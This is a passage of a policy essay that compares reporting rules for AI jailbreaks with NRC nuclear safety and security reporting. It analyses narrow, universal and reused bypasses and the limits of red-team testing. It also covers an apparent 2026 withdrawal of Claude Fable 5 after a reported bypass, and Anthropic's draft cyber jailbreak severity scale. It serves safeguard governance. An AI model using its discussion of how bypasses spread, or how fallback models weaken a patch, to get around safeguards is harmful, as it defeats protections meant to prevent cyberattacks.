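With p at 5.76%, secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones for publication to be worthwhile. With p at 12.7%, they would have to do about 7 times as much, and at 40%, 1.5 times as much. If duplicates are as common as Torvalds thinks, p is close to 1 and there is little reason to keep the flaw secret.

The calculation favors disclosure more when a model runs on its developer's servers. C_pub is large for ordinary software partly because users take months to install a fix, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix a bypass for everyone and then publish it. Rescorla accepts that the balance changes if a vendor can repair a flaw without revealing it. Downloaded copies of a model are an exception. A confidential report to a regulator isn't publication, so it should add little risk as long as nobody leaks it.

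### Six hard cases

The three readings lead to different answers in practice. The table applies each to six situations that a reporting rule for AI would have to address.

| Case | Existence reading | Baseline reading | Knowledge reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A narrow bypass that only one trusted reporter knows | Degraded | Only if the developer claimed to stop narrow bypasses | Hardly degraded, unless others are likely to find it |
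| B. A published universal bypass | Degraded | Degraded if the developer claimed more resistance | Degraded, especially if the bypass was hard to find |
| C. A bypass that yields only what other models give freely | Degraded | Degraded if the developer claimed the model would refuse | Not degraded in any way that helps an attacker |
| D. A patched wording whose wider class stays open | Still degraded | Degraded if the remaining bypasses are easier to find than claimed | Degraded, since people know where to look |
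| E. An old bypass that works on a new model | Degraded | Degraded from release if the developer claimed resistance | Easy to attack from release, with no new discovery |
| F. A filter that someone switched off by mistake | Degraded, but no more than before | Degraded | Not degraded until someone notices |

The knowledge reading works best for the narrow bypass in case A. Attack effort has fallen for only one person, who doesn't intend to attack, and CNAS measures severity partly by how many people can obtain or reproduce a bypass. But the developer can't know whether anyone else has found the bypass. How the reporter found it offers a clue. If it took months of unusual work, something like the 5.76% a year that Ablon and Bogart measured may be a reasonable guess at the chance that someone else will find it. If the reporter ran a public tool overnight, the developer would do better to follow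 Torvalds and assume that others have it too.

A published universal bypass (case B) also fits the knowledge reading, because publication can turn days of expert work into a few minutes for anyone. But the knowledge reading measures a change in effort, so a safeguard that was always easy to defeat would hardly count as degraded, although a regulator would presumably want to hear about it. For example, finding a universal bypass for Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $58, so publishing one would save an attacker at most that sum plus the cost of the tools. The baseline reading would count such a safeguard as degraded only if the developer had claimed it was stronger.

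The readings differ most in Case C. Suppose a bypass gets a model to explain something that its developer promised it would refuse, but several other models explain it to anyone who asks. On the baseline reading the safeguard is degraded, while on the knowledge reading nothing has changed, because an attacker could already get the information elsewhere with no effort. Both are correct, the first about the safeguard and the second about the danger.

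The knowledge reading is more useful in case C for deciding whether anyone needs to act quickly, but it has two weaknesses. The person who reports a bypass has rarely tried everything it might unlock, so "only what other models give freely" may describe only what the reporter thought to ask for. The excuse is also circular if every company can use it. Two developers could each dismiss a bypass because the other's model gives the same answer.

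The existence reading is most useful when a developer blocks one wording but similar ones still work (case D). Closing the report because one example has stopped working would be misleading, since the underlying weakness is still there. Ordinary software has the same problem. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. For example, the Stagefright flaws in Android let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a media message. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for the original flaw left many related ones open, and that independent researchers found several of those more than once.

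It is hard to decide where a class of bypasses ends. If it includes everything that works for a similar reason, it could be widened to cover every mistake the model makes, and no developer could ever close a report. A practical limit would be the effort needed to get from the patched wording to wording that works. If a tester who knows the old bypass can find a variant in an hour, the patch has achieved very little.

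An old bypass that works on a new model (case E) is a latent condition in Reason's sense, since the developer built the weakness into the model before release. Old weaknesses are also common in new versions of software, as the 87 old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD suggest. But 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed since the start of that study, so many of its old flaws stayed where they were. A new AI model may have entirely new weights and still share its predecessor's weakness, perhaps because the developer trained it in a similar way.

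On the baseline reading, the new model falls short of its specification from the first day, even though it has not deteriorated. That seems right and matches the nuclear treatment of wrongly designed equipment. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell to a bypass already published for an earlier model, would count as degraded only if DeepSeek had specified some level of resistance. The knowledge reading shows that the new model is easy to attack, but it provides no moment of discovery that could start a deadline, so somebody has to run the old bypasses against the new model.

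Ablon and Bogart describe the reverse situation, in which programmers unknowingly remove a vulnerability when they rewrite code, but attackers can still exploit it in older versions. They also call some vulnerabilities "immortal" because the vendor no longer updates the product. Downloaded copies of AI models are in a similar position, so a developer could truthfully say its current model is sound while many people were still using a flawed one.

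The baseline reading works best when someone switches off a filter by mistake (case F). No attacker is involved, and this is about as close as an AI safeguard can come to a failed valve. On the existence reading, the safeguard was already degraded, so calling it degraded doesn't show that it has become much worse. On the knowledge reading, there is nothing to report until somebody discovers the gap, even though every dangerous request until then has one less layer to get past. The best objection to the baseline reading here is that the other layers may still have stopped every such request. Whether the safeguards as a whole are degraded then depends on whether the developer made its claim about the filter or about the complete system.

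This last case also shows a gap in premise 3, which covers only discovered bypasses. An AI safeguard can be seriously degraded even if nobody has found a bypass.

Most of the difficulties shrink if the developer states its baseline as attack effort and measures that effort against what attackers already know. For example, it might claim that a skilled team with access to all published techniques would need at least 100 hours to find a universal bypass for biological weapons. Publishing such a bypass would then bring an unchanged safeguard below its baseline, and switching off a filter might do the same. A narrow bypass would not breach this claim, but an old universal bypass that works on a new model would breach it from the day of release. The developer would still need to judge separately how dangerous the answers are, to deal with bypasses that yield only what other models give freely.

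Under this definition, premise 3 is false as a general claim. Every bypass may reveal a latent weakness, but if a developer specified a safeguard only to stop casual users, a universal bypass that took experts six hours to find does not show that the safeguard is degraded. That would be a poor specification for a model that could help someone build a weapon, and the definition does not prevent a developer from choosing it.

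## How nuclear regulation treats attackers

The NRC defines the attacker that a nuclear plant must prepare for, so the plant's owner cannot choose a weak one. Part 73 of Title 10 contains security rules against sabotage of a plant and theft of its material, with reporting deadlines separate from those in sections 50.72 and 50.73. Premise 1, that regulators wrote the nuclear reporting criteria for unintended failures, does not account for Part 73.

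The security reporting system is older than the 1983 safety rules. The first edition of the NRC's guide to security reports came out in February 1981, according to the current edition, *Physical Security Event Notifications, Reports, and Records* (2024). At the time, plants had to telephone the NRC within 1 hour or 24 hours, depending on the event. In 1987 the NRC replaced the 24-hour call with a record kept on site. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it asked plants to report an attack within 15 minutes, and in 2023 it rewrote the rules.

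### The design basis threat

Section 73.1 defines the design basis threat, the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. It has one version for sabotage that would release radioactive material and another for the theft of nuclear material. The sabotage version describes well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an insider, and it includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC does not publish the guidance that contains specifics such as the quantity of explosives. The threat focuses on non-state attackers, so a plant's guards need not be able to repel a foreign army.

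The design basis threat serves the same purpose in security as the design basis does in safety. Engineers check a vehicle barrier against an assumed truck bomb, much as they check a circuit breaker against the radiation from an assumed accident.

Section 73.55 of the federal regulations, *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, requires a plant to be able to detect, assess, interdict and neutralise this attacker at all times. Physical barriers must deter attackers, delay them or help control access. A fence has to slow attackers long enough for sensors to detect them and armed guards to reach them, but nobody expects it to be impossible to cut. Every fence therefore has a known weakness, and no plant reports its fence as degraded because of it.

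The plant also has to identify its target sets, which are combinations of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to disable together to seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. For example, if any one of three pumps could cool the core, the set would include all three. Target sets resemble the sets of failures in a fault tree. The plant has to consider cyberattacks when it identifies target sets and check whether later changes to the equipment alter them.

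Section 73.55 requires defence in depth as well. Vital equipment must normally be behind at least two physical barriers. An insider with a valid badge can walk through both, which makes insiders a shared cause of failure. The plant must therefore also monitor whether people with access remain trustworthy.

### Mock attacks

Plants test these arrangements in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks the site and the guards try to stop it. Existing rules require four smaller tactical drills a year, and every member of each security shift must take part in one force-on-force exercise a year. The NRC's *modernizing security requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would cut the drills to two a year and require each guard to take part in a force-on-force exercise only once every three years. Each plant would still hold at least one force-on-force exercise a year.

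In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners also decided to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028, after which plants will lead them and the NRC will observe, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). According to an NRC fact sheet (2026), plants will contribute more to the attack scenarios, but the agency will keep the power to review and approve them.

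The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the NRC's June proposal would let plant owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. The NRC says its current rules reflect past threats and technologies. It estimates that the proposal would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry, and argues that guards' training programmes are now mature enough to need fewer exercises.

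The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulation finalised under the same executive order.

AI tests give some reason to side with the critics of the exercises. In FAR.AI's tests, attacks picked by an experienced tester worked more than ten times as often as attacks picked at random by a computer. The person who designs a mock attack can affect the result just as much, and a plant's owner has little reason to want a hard one.

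### From a 15-minute call to a logbook

Section 73.1200 of the eCFR, *Notification of physical security events*, sets four deadlines for telephoning the NRC. Plants record less serious matters on site.

| Deadline | What the plant has found |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An attack that is under way or imminent, or an official warning of one within 12 hours |
| 1 hour | Reason to believe that someone has stolen nuclear material, seriously damaged the reactor or interrupted its operation by tampering, or has tried or threatened to |
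| 4 hours | An unauthorised person who got in or tried to, or a newly found vulnerability that could defeat the protection of a target set |
| 8 hours | A weakness that could let someone in, if the plant did not compensate for it in time |
| 24 hours, record only | A weakness that could have let someone in, if the plant did compensate for it in time |

The 15-minute call is mainly meant to help other sites. An attack on one plant could be the first of several, and an early call lets the NRC warn the rest. A plant under attack may call the police first.

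Most calls lead to a written report within 60 days. Section 73.1205, *Written follow-up reports of physical security events* in the eCFR, requires the report to cover the cause, any relevant earlier events, and what the plant did about the problem. The June proposal would drop the written report after 15-minute and 8-hour calls. The agency reasons that NRC staff would go to the site after an attack anyway, and that they can follow up the minor cases at the next routine inspection.

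The difference between the last two rows of the table is the compensatory measure, a temporary substitute protection the plant uses while it fixes a weakness, such as a guard posted where an alarm has failed. The plant's NRC-approved security plan sets how quickly the measure must be in place.

Section 73.1210 in the eCFR, *Recordkeeping of physical security events*, covers these records. Paragraph (c) applies when a "failure, degradation, or discovered vulnerability" in a security system could have let an unauthorised person, explosives or other contraband into certain areas, but the plant set up compensatory measures in time. Each record must include when the weakness began, when it was discovered, its cause, whether earlier repairs had failed, and what the plant did. The plant uses the records to look for trends. The NRC calls one form of this record a "safeguards event log", using "safeguards"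 in its nuclear sense. Plants must keep sensitive details in their reports and records secret, since a list of weaknesses would help attackers.

Paragraph (c) helps premise 3, which treats every discovered bypass as a degraded condition. The paragraph lists "degradation" and "discovered vulnerability" separately but handles them the same way. A security manager who finds a blind spot in the cameras therefore doesn't have to decide whether the camera system has degraded or always had the flaw. Another paragraph does use a baseline. It covers acts that could reduce the security programme's effectiveness below what the plant committed to in its approved plan.

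A plant must call the NRC within four hours if it discovers a previously unrecognised vulnerability that could prevent it from carrying out its strategy for protecting a target set. It must call even if it has already compensated for the vulnerability. For a minor weakness, a good temporary fix means the plant can record it in the logbook instead of calling.

The NRC's security guide is also much stricter about evaluation time than the safety guidance of the same month. The safety guidance lets an operator finish its evaluation before the reporting clock starts. Under the security guide, the clock starts when a "cognizant individual", usually a supervisor, observes the problem or hears of it. The operator may analyse the problem but must reach a conclusion before the deadline. If it is still unsure, it should phone in the report and retract it later if necessary.

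Intent matters for only some events. A weakness that nobody has used, for example, involves no intent to investigate. If a worker operates a control without permission, the plant may try to determine whether this was sabotage or a mistake, and an honest mistake usually goes into the record. The plant has to decide this before the deadline too.

### A gap in the fence

Suppose a guard on night patrol finds a gap big enough for a person under the fence around a plant's protected area, the zone inside the outer security perimeter. Heavy rain has washed away the ground there, and there is no sign that anyone has been near it. The guard radios the shift supervisor. The plant's security plan allows 10 minutes (an invented figure) from that call to set up a compensatory measure.

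If the supervisor has an officer watching the gap within 10 minutes, the plant doesn't have to call the NRC, but it must record the gap, its cause and the repair date within 24 hours. If the officer arrives after 40 minutes, the plant must call within 8 hours and, under the present rules, send a written report within 60 days. The second case has stricter requirements because the plant lacked both the barrier and its approved substitute for half an hour, even though the gap was no wider and no attacker came in either case.

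| What the plant finds | Compensated in time | Not compensated in time |
|---|---|---|
| A gap, with no sign of an intruder | Record within 24 hours | Call within 8 hours |
| A gap that someone cut while trying to get in | Call within 4 hours | Call within 4 hours |
| A gap that an unauthorised person came through | Call within 4 hours | Call within 4 hours |
| A gap that reveals a new way to defeat the protection of a target set | Call within 4 hours | Call within 4 hours |
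| A gap that armed attackers are using | Call within 15 minutes | Call within 15 minutes |

Plant staff need to know whether they compensated for the gap quickly enough, what access it could have allowed, and whether anyone used it or tried to. A security officer can usually answer these questions within hours, partly because the NRC has already done the harder work of deciding what kind of attacker to assume. The supervisor never has to estimate how likely an attack was that night, which also avoids the dispute among terrorism analysts over whether experts can put probabilities on attacks.

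The example shows how the NRC avoids the dilemma in premise 4, where a regulator must collect either everything or nothing useful. The plant records nearly every weakness that could have let someone in, but reports only some by telephone. The disadvantage is that the NRC may not learn of a compensated weakness until an inspector reads the record. If ten plants bought the same faulty sensor and each promptly posted a guard, the NRC might take some time to notice the pattern.

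### Cyberattacks on nuclear plants

Section 73.77 covers cyberattacks on plants, which makes it the nuclear rule closest in subject to AI safeguards. In the January 2025 text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a plant has one hour to report a cyberattack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions. It has four hours if the attack could have harmed them, or if the suspected attacker has access to the systems. It has eight hours to report behaviour that may be preparation for an attack, such as intelligence gathering.

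Section 73.77 doesn't require a plant to call the regulator about vulnerabilities and weaknesses in its cybersecurity programme. The plant must record them within 24 hours, whether or not it compensated for them in time. An unpatched software flaw would therefore usually be less urgent under section 73.77 than an unguarded gap would be under section 73.1200.

There is almost no experience with this rule, so it is a less useful model for AI than one might expect. According to the NRC, no plant has ever made a notification under section 73.77. Plants have used the safety rules or section 73.1200 instead, depending on the function affected. The June proposal would make this official by removing the separate cyber notifications. Without any notifications, there is no way to tell from experience whether the triggers were well chosen, but the lack of them does suggest that operators find it easier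 to report by what was at risk than by whether the cause involved a computer.

### What changes when the attackers are remote

A developer could ask much the same questions about a bypass as a nuclear plant operator asks about a gap: whether the developer quickly put a substitute protection in place, what someone could have obtained through the bypass, and whether anyone used it. The answers don't depend on how many people might want to misuse the model. Several other parts of the nuclear system apply poorly to AI, mainly because of how the attackers work.

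People who attack a nuclear plant have to go there and face armed guards. A failed attempt may end in death or prison, so very few people try, and the authorities learn something important from each attempt. That is why a plant must report even an attempted entry within four hours. But an attacker can target an AI model from another country and may lose only an account. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts against a single set of classifiers. If developers had to report every attempted bypass, the regulator would receive the flood of reports predicted in premise 4.

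Compensation is also harder to judge for AI safeguards. An officer posted at a gap in a fence stops anyone who comes that way, and a supervisor can see that the officer is there. A filter that blocks only the reported wording of a bypass is a poor substitute, so the developer has to test its filter against variants before it can honestly claim to have compensated for the weakness. Cruder measures, such as switching off the affected feature or restricting it to vetted customers, are easier to verify but would inconvenience legitimate users. If the nuclear rule were applied literally to models with downloadable weights, every serious bypass would count as uncompensated, because no substitute protection can reach the existing copies.

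The fence example also assumes that a gap is found fairly soon, but a bypass may have worked since the model's release, months before any honest person noticed. A developer that keeps records of its users' requests can look for earlier uses of the bypass, which can put it in a better position than a plant that has to search for an intruder who may have left no trace. If the developer finds an earlier use, the case resembles an actual entry rather than an unused gap.

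The biggest gap on the AI side is the lack of an officially defined attacker. The nuclear questions are easy to answer because the NRC has approved a security plan for each plant, and each plan assumes the design basis threat, which is the NRC's official description of the attacker. No public rule defines an attacker for American AI developers to plan against, so each developer still chooses its own.

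### A design basis threat for AI

A government could write a design basis threat for AI. The nuclear version shows that an official attacker doesn't have to be a prediction. It is a decision about how strong an attack the owner must be able to defeat, and officials can make that decision without knowing who will attack or when. The nuclear threat has separate versions for sabotage and theft, and an AI threat would probably need one version for people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface and another for people who try to steal the weights. The misuse version would have to specify at least:

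- the outcome to prevent, such as useful help throughout a biological weapons project
- the attackers' skill, both in getting past safeguards and in the dangerous subject itself
- their time, money, computing power and number of accounts
- their access, for example whether they are ordinary customers, vetted users with fewer restrictions or employees
- what they know at the start, which should include every published bypass and any that worked on the developer's earlier models
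- how often they may succeed
- how many of them there are, and whether they share what they find
- when the specification expires.

The acceptable rate of successful attacks cannot realistically be zero. In 2016 the NRC's commissioners decided that, even for nuclear plants, "high assurance" in the security rules means the same as "reasonable assurance" in the safety rules, and that nobody should apply the security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

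But a low rate is very hard to meet. Suppose the official attacker is a team that can spend 200 hours looking for a universal bypass, and the standard allows it a 5% chance of success. If the chance is the same in every hour, finding a bypass must take about 3,900 hours on average. Anthropic's 1,700 hours of testing without a universal bypass would show, at 95% confidence, only that the average is at least about 570 hours, even if the testers were as good as the official attacker. Showing by testing alone that the safeguards meet the standard would take nearly 12,000 hours without a universal bypass.

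The number of attackers matters even more. If 100 such teams search independently, each with a 5% chance of finding a bypass, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and that team can share the bypass with the others. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the average search would have to take about 390,000 hours, which no test could plausibly demonstrate.

This is a strong objection to a design basis threat used only to test how long the safeguards can hold out. At a nuclear plant, the barriers only have to delay the attackers until the guards arrive. An AI standard could likewise give credit for the response. It might require the developer to detect a team within the first few hours of its search for a bypass, close its accounts, and fix any bypass the team finds before it can spread. The 200 hours would then be available only to an attacker who could avoid detection for that long.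 Determined attackers can open new accounts, so the standard would have to state how many accounts the official attacker has and how well the developer must link them. Mock attacks on the live product could test all of this, and they are cheaper and more realistic than those at a nuclear plant because the testers can use real attacks without endangering anyone.

A threat specification for AI would also go out of date faster than the nuclear one, which covers guns, explosives and vehicles. Those change slowly, although the attacks of 2001 still exposed risks that the NRC's rules had not addressed. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers would have forced an immediate revision of any specification written in hours of human effort. If the specification assumed that attackers start out knowing every published technique, it would cover some of these changes automatically,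 but officials would still have to review the budgets, perhaps every few months.

Models with downloadable weights would have great difficulty meeting a standard that depends on the developer's response, but an idea in the NRC's June proposal could apply to them. The NRC would exempt a plant from most of section 73.55 if the plant could show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release above a set radiation dose, even with no guards, alarms or operators to intervene. The developer of a downloadable model could try to make a similar case by showing that the official attacker could do no serious harm with the model, even after removing every safeguard.

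## The Claude Fable 5 withdrawal and the severity scales that followed

Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a single reported bypass. No public rule defined what kind of attacker the model had to withstand, so Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to decide how much the bypass mattered. The case is close to a test of premise 3, because officials acted as if one discovered bypass meant the safeguards were no longer good enough.

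### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work.

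Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report within days. CNAS says officials heard that researchers at several other companies had got past the safeguards too, and that Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable access to the model. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive.

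The directive barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) adds that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before. Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality.

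On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

Mythos 5 came back first even though it has weaker safeguards. The government had approved the organisations that could use it, and this control over access presumably made up for the missing classifiers. Anthropic could not vet the general public in the same way.

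For Fable 5, Anthropic instead trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If the remaining misses were random, someone who kept trying would get through at most about once in every hundred attempts, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not variants of it. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but Anthropic does not say how much more often.

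When Fable 5 blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user who tries the reported technique may therefore still get much the same answer, unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 stop the request. This is harmless if Anthropic is right about the bypass, but if the officials were right, the repair is weaker than the 99% figure makes it seem.

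### How serious was the bypass?

Officials understandably wanted to act quickly, because the safeguards were all that separated the public from a model with exceptional hacking ability. The administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", and the researchers had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. In the first days, nobody could be sure that the technique wouldn't also unlock the rest of Mythos 5's capabilities, and the company that called it narrow had the most to lose from a shutdown. Two weeks without a product is expensive, but a government can reverse a shutdown, while it can't undo attacks on power grids or banks.

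CNAS's account implies that officials wanted the model switched off until the known bypass was fixed. Applied generally, this standard would keep any comparably capable model off the market whenever someone knew a way around its safeguards. A stricter standard would require safeguards that nobody can get around.

Anthropic at first described the problem as a potential narrow bypass supported only by "verbal evidence". After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, it tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to the new model and involved only routine defensive work.

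As part of its defence, Anthropic has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic therefore recognises minor bypasses as well as narrow and universal ones. A minor bypass gets the model to do something inside the margin that the classifiers would normally block but that is very unlikely to cause harm.

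Anthropic puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor category. The reasoning resembles how the NRC treats a steam generator tube that is worn but not severely degraded. But a plant's technical specifications set numerical requirements for the tube before anyone inspects it. Anthropic announced at launch that it had tuned the safeguards to be cautious, but it published its detailed list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block only after the dispute ended.

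That list, which Anthropic released in July, doesn't fully fit its account of the bypass. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow much of it. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, with no exception for those that other models could write. Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. An official who read the list literally would put that code outside the safety margin, though one can argue that a demonstration falls well short of a usable weapon.

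The comparison with other models also has a weakness. A flaw is much easier to find when its existence and location are already known, and Anthropic does not say how much its testers told the other models. The result for the demonstration code is still fairly convincing, because that task started from the vulnerability.

Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, the government's specialists thought highly of the original safeguards, though another part of the department had restricted the model because of them.

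Security specialists doubted that anyone could meet the stricter demand. CNAS wrote that bypasses "should be no surprise", and Resilient Cyber treats them as a permanent class of security problem that should be graded by severity. Anthropic had said at launch that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. Its model card for Fable 5, which describes the model and its tests, reported a successful attack. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. But Anthropic said on 30 June that no one had found a universal bypass, so the institute's technique presumably had a limited range.

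Fixing one known bypass, by contrast, is feasible, and Anthropic did it in under three weeks. But the same demand would recur with each new bypass. Anthropic expects people to find many minor bypasses and some narrow harmful ones. If each took the model offline for nineteen days, twenty a year would be enough to keep it off the market permanently.

### If any bypass disqualifies a model

A rule that any bypass disqualifies a model would have disqualified practically every model, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two did much worse than Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests. The rule would therefore remove models in the order somebody reported their bypasses to the government, which has little to do with how weak their safeguards are.

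A small weakness matters more in a model with exceptional abilities, which is a good reason to judge a bypass by what it lets an attacker do. Officials and Anthropic could agree that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards and still disagree completely about the danger, because the existence of a bypass doesn't establish what an attacker can do with it.

The rule would also discourage people from finding and reporting weaknesses. A developer that could lose its product over a minor finding has little reason to invite outside testers. A researcher may hesitate to report something if millions of users might lose access. The NRC can tell plant operators to report when in doubt partly because most reports cause them little disruption. Operators would probably look less carefully for gaps in a fence if every report of one closed the plant for weeks.

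Losing the models also hurt defenders, since Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5 to protect software. But when the dispute ended, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses, began to create a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant bypasses. Some of this might have happened without the dispute, as Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years.

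CNAS concludes from the episode that the government needs a standing process. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. They would also receive reports of new bypasses, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, and judge its severity before anyone chose a response. The response could be to patch the bypass, restrict access to people with a verified identity, or cut off public access. In June the government had no such assessment and went almost directly to cutting off public access.

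FAR.AI has suggested a different kind of threshold, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It consists entirely of defences that at least some developers already use in their products. A regulator could check whether those defences are in place without waiting for someone to break them. But a company could have every defence on the list and still configure them badly, which only an attack would reveal.

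### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's own response was a scale for grading bypasses. It published an early draft in July, after working on it with its Glasswing partners. Amazon, which reported the bypass, is one of those partners, along with Microsoft and Google, so it is also helping to decide how to grade future bypasses.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only cybersecurity. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the multiple were five, for example, a critical bypass would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

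Whoever grades a bypass scores it on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if many of the answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones.
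- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to having a working attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, and one that works on the first or second try scores high.
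- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows a lot about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker has to be at working with AI models. A bypass that only a very skilled prompter could use, but that produced an attack no human expert could have devised, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

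The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. The grader may raise the provisional level but may not lower it.

Without the rule about zero, simple addition would overrate some jailbreaks. A well-known trick that works every time and on many tasks could collect points on three axes even if it produced only material from a beginners' textbook. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A bypass that yields a harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials contain the same thing.

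The floor exists because a sum can also understate the danger. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a level, and allows for others. A single output may be severe enough on its own, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. The developer may have no way to fix the weakness soon, or the bypass may become materially worse when combined with others that are still open.

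None of the four axes measures whether an attacker has already used the bypass, although that is one of the main questions about a gap in a nuclear plant's fence. Anthropic does consider use when it decides how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a bypass that someone is actively using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems, and it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for that class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But the draft gives no guidance on how less extreme use should affect the score, such as when a few suspicious accounts used the technique last month.

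### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the rule about capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. Log4Shell became public in December 2021. Anthropic asks how severe a bypass would be if it got an AI model to find this vulnerability at different times.

Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw. The bypass would then have given an attacker a capability that nobody else had, so it is severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass adds no capability. Scoring therefore stops at CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

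Suppose also that the technique finds only Log4Shell, and that the person who discovered it has told only the developer. The scoring under the draft's rules would be roughly as follows.

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, since nothing else finds the flaw | 0, since every scanner finds it |
| Breadth | 0, since the technique works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
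| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the effort needed | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0, since the reporter keeps it confidential | Not scored |
| Result | A total that the grader may raise | CJS-0 |

In the 2021 case, the bypass scores zero on two of the four axes, although it reveals a critical hole in software that much of the internet was running. The grader would have to use the floor rule to raise the level, and Anthropic's reason about new critical vulnerabilities in widely used software fits exactly. It is slightly worrying that the rating of such an obvious emergency depends on the grader's discretion.

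The present-day case has a different problem, which is that the grader assesses capability gain before breadth. A tester demonstrating a bypass may well choose a famous vulnerability like Log4Shell because it is safe to discuss. The capability gain for that vulnerability is zero, and if the grader stops there, nobody asks about breadth. But the same technique might also get the model to find flaws that no scanner detects.

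Anthropic found that other models could do everything in the Amazon report, which would apparently make that bypass CJS-0 as well. The officials would presumably have disputed this score, so the scale would not have ended the argument. But it would have turned a general dispute about danger into a question that a laboratory can test within days, namely whether the technique unlocks anything that other models can't do.

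### The CNAS axes and the Frontier Model Forum scale

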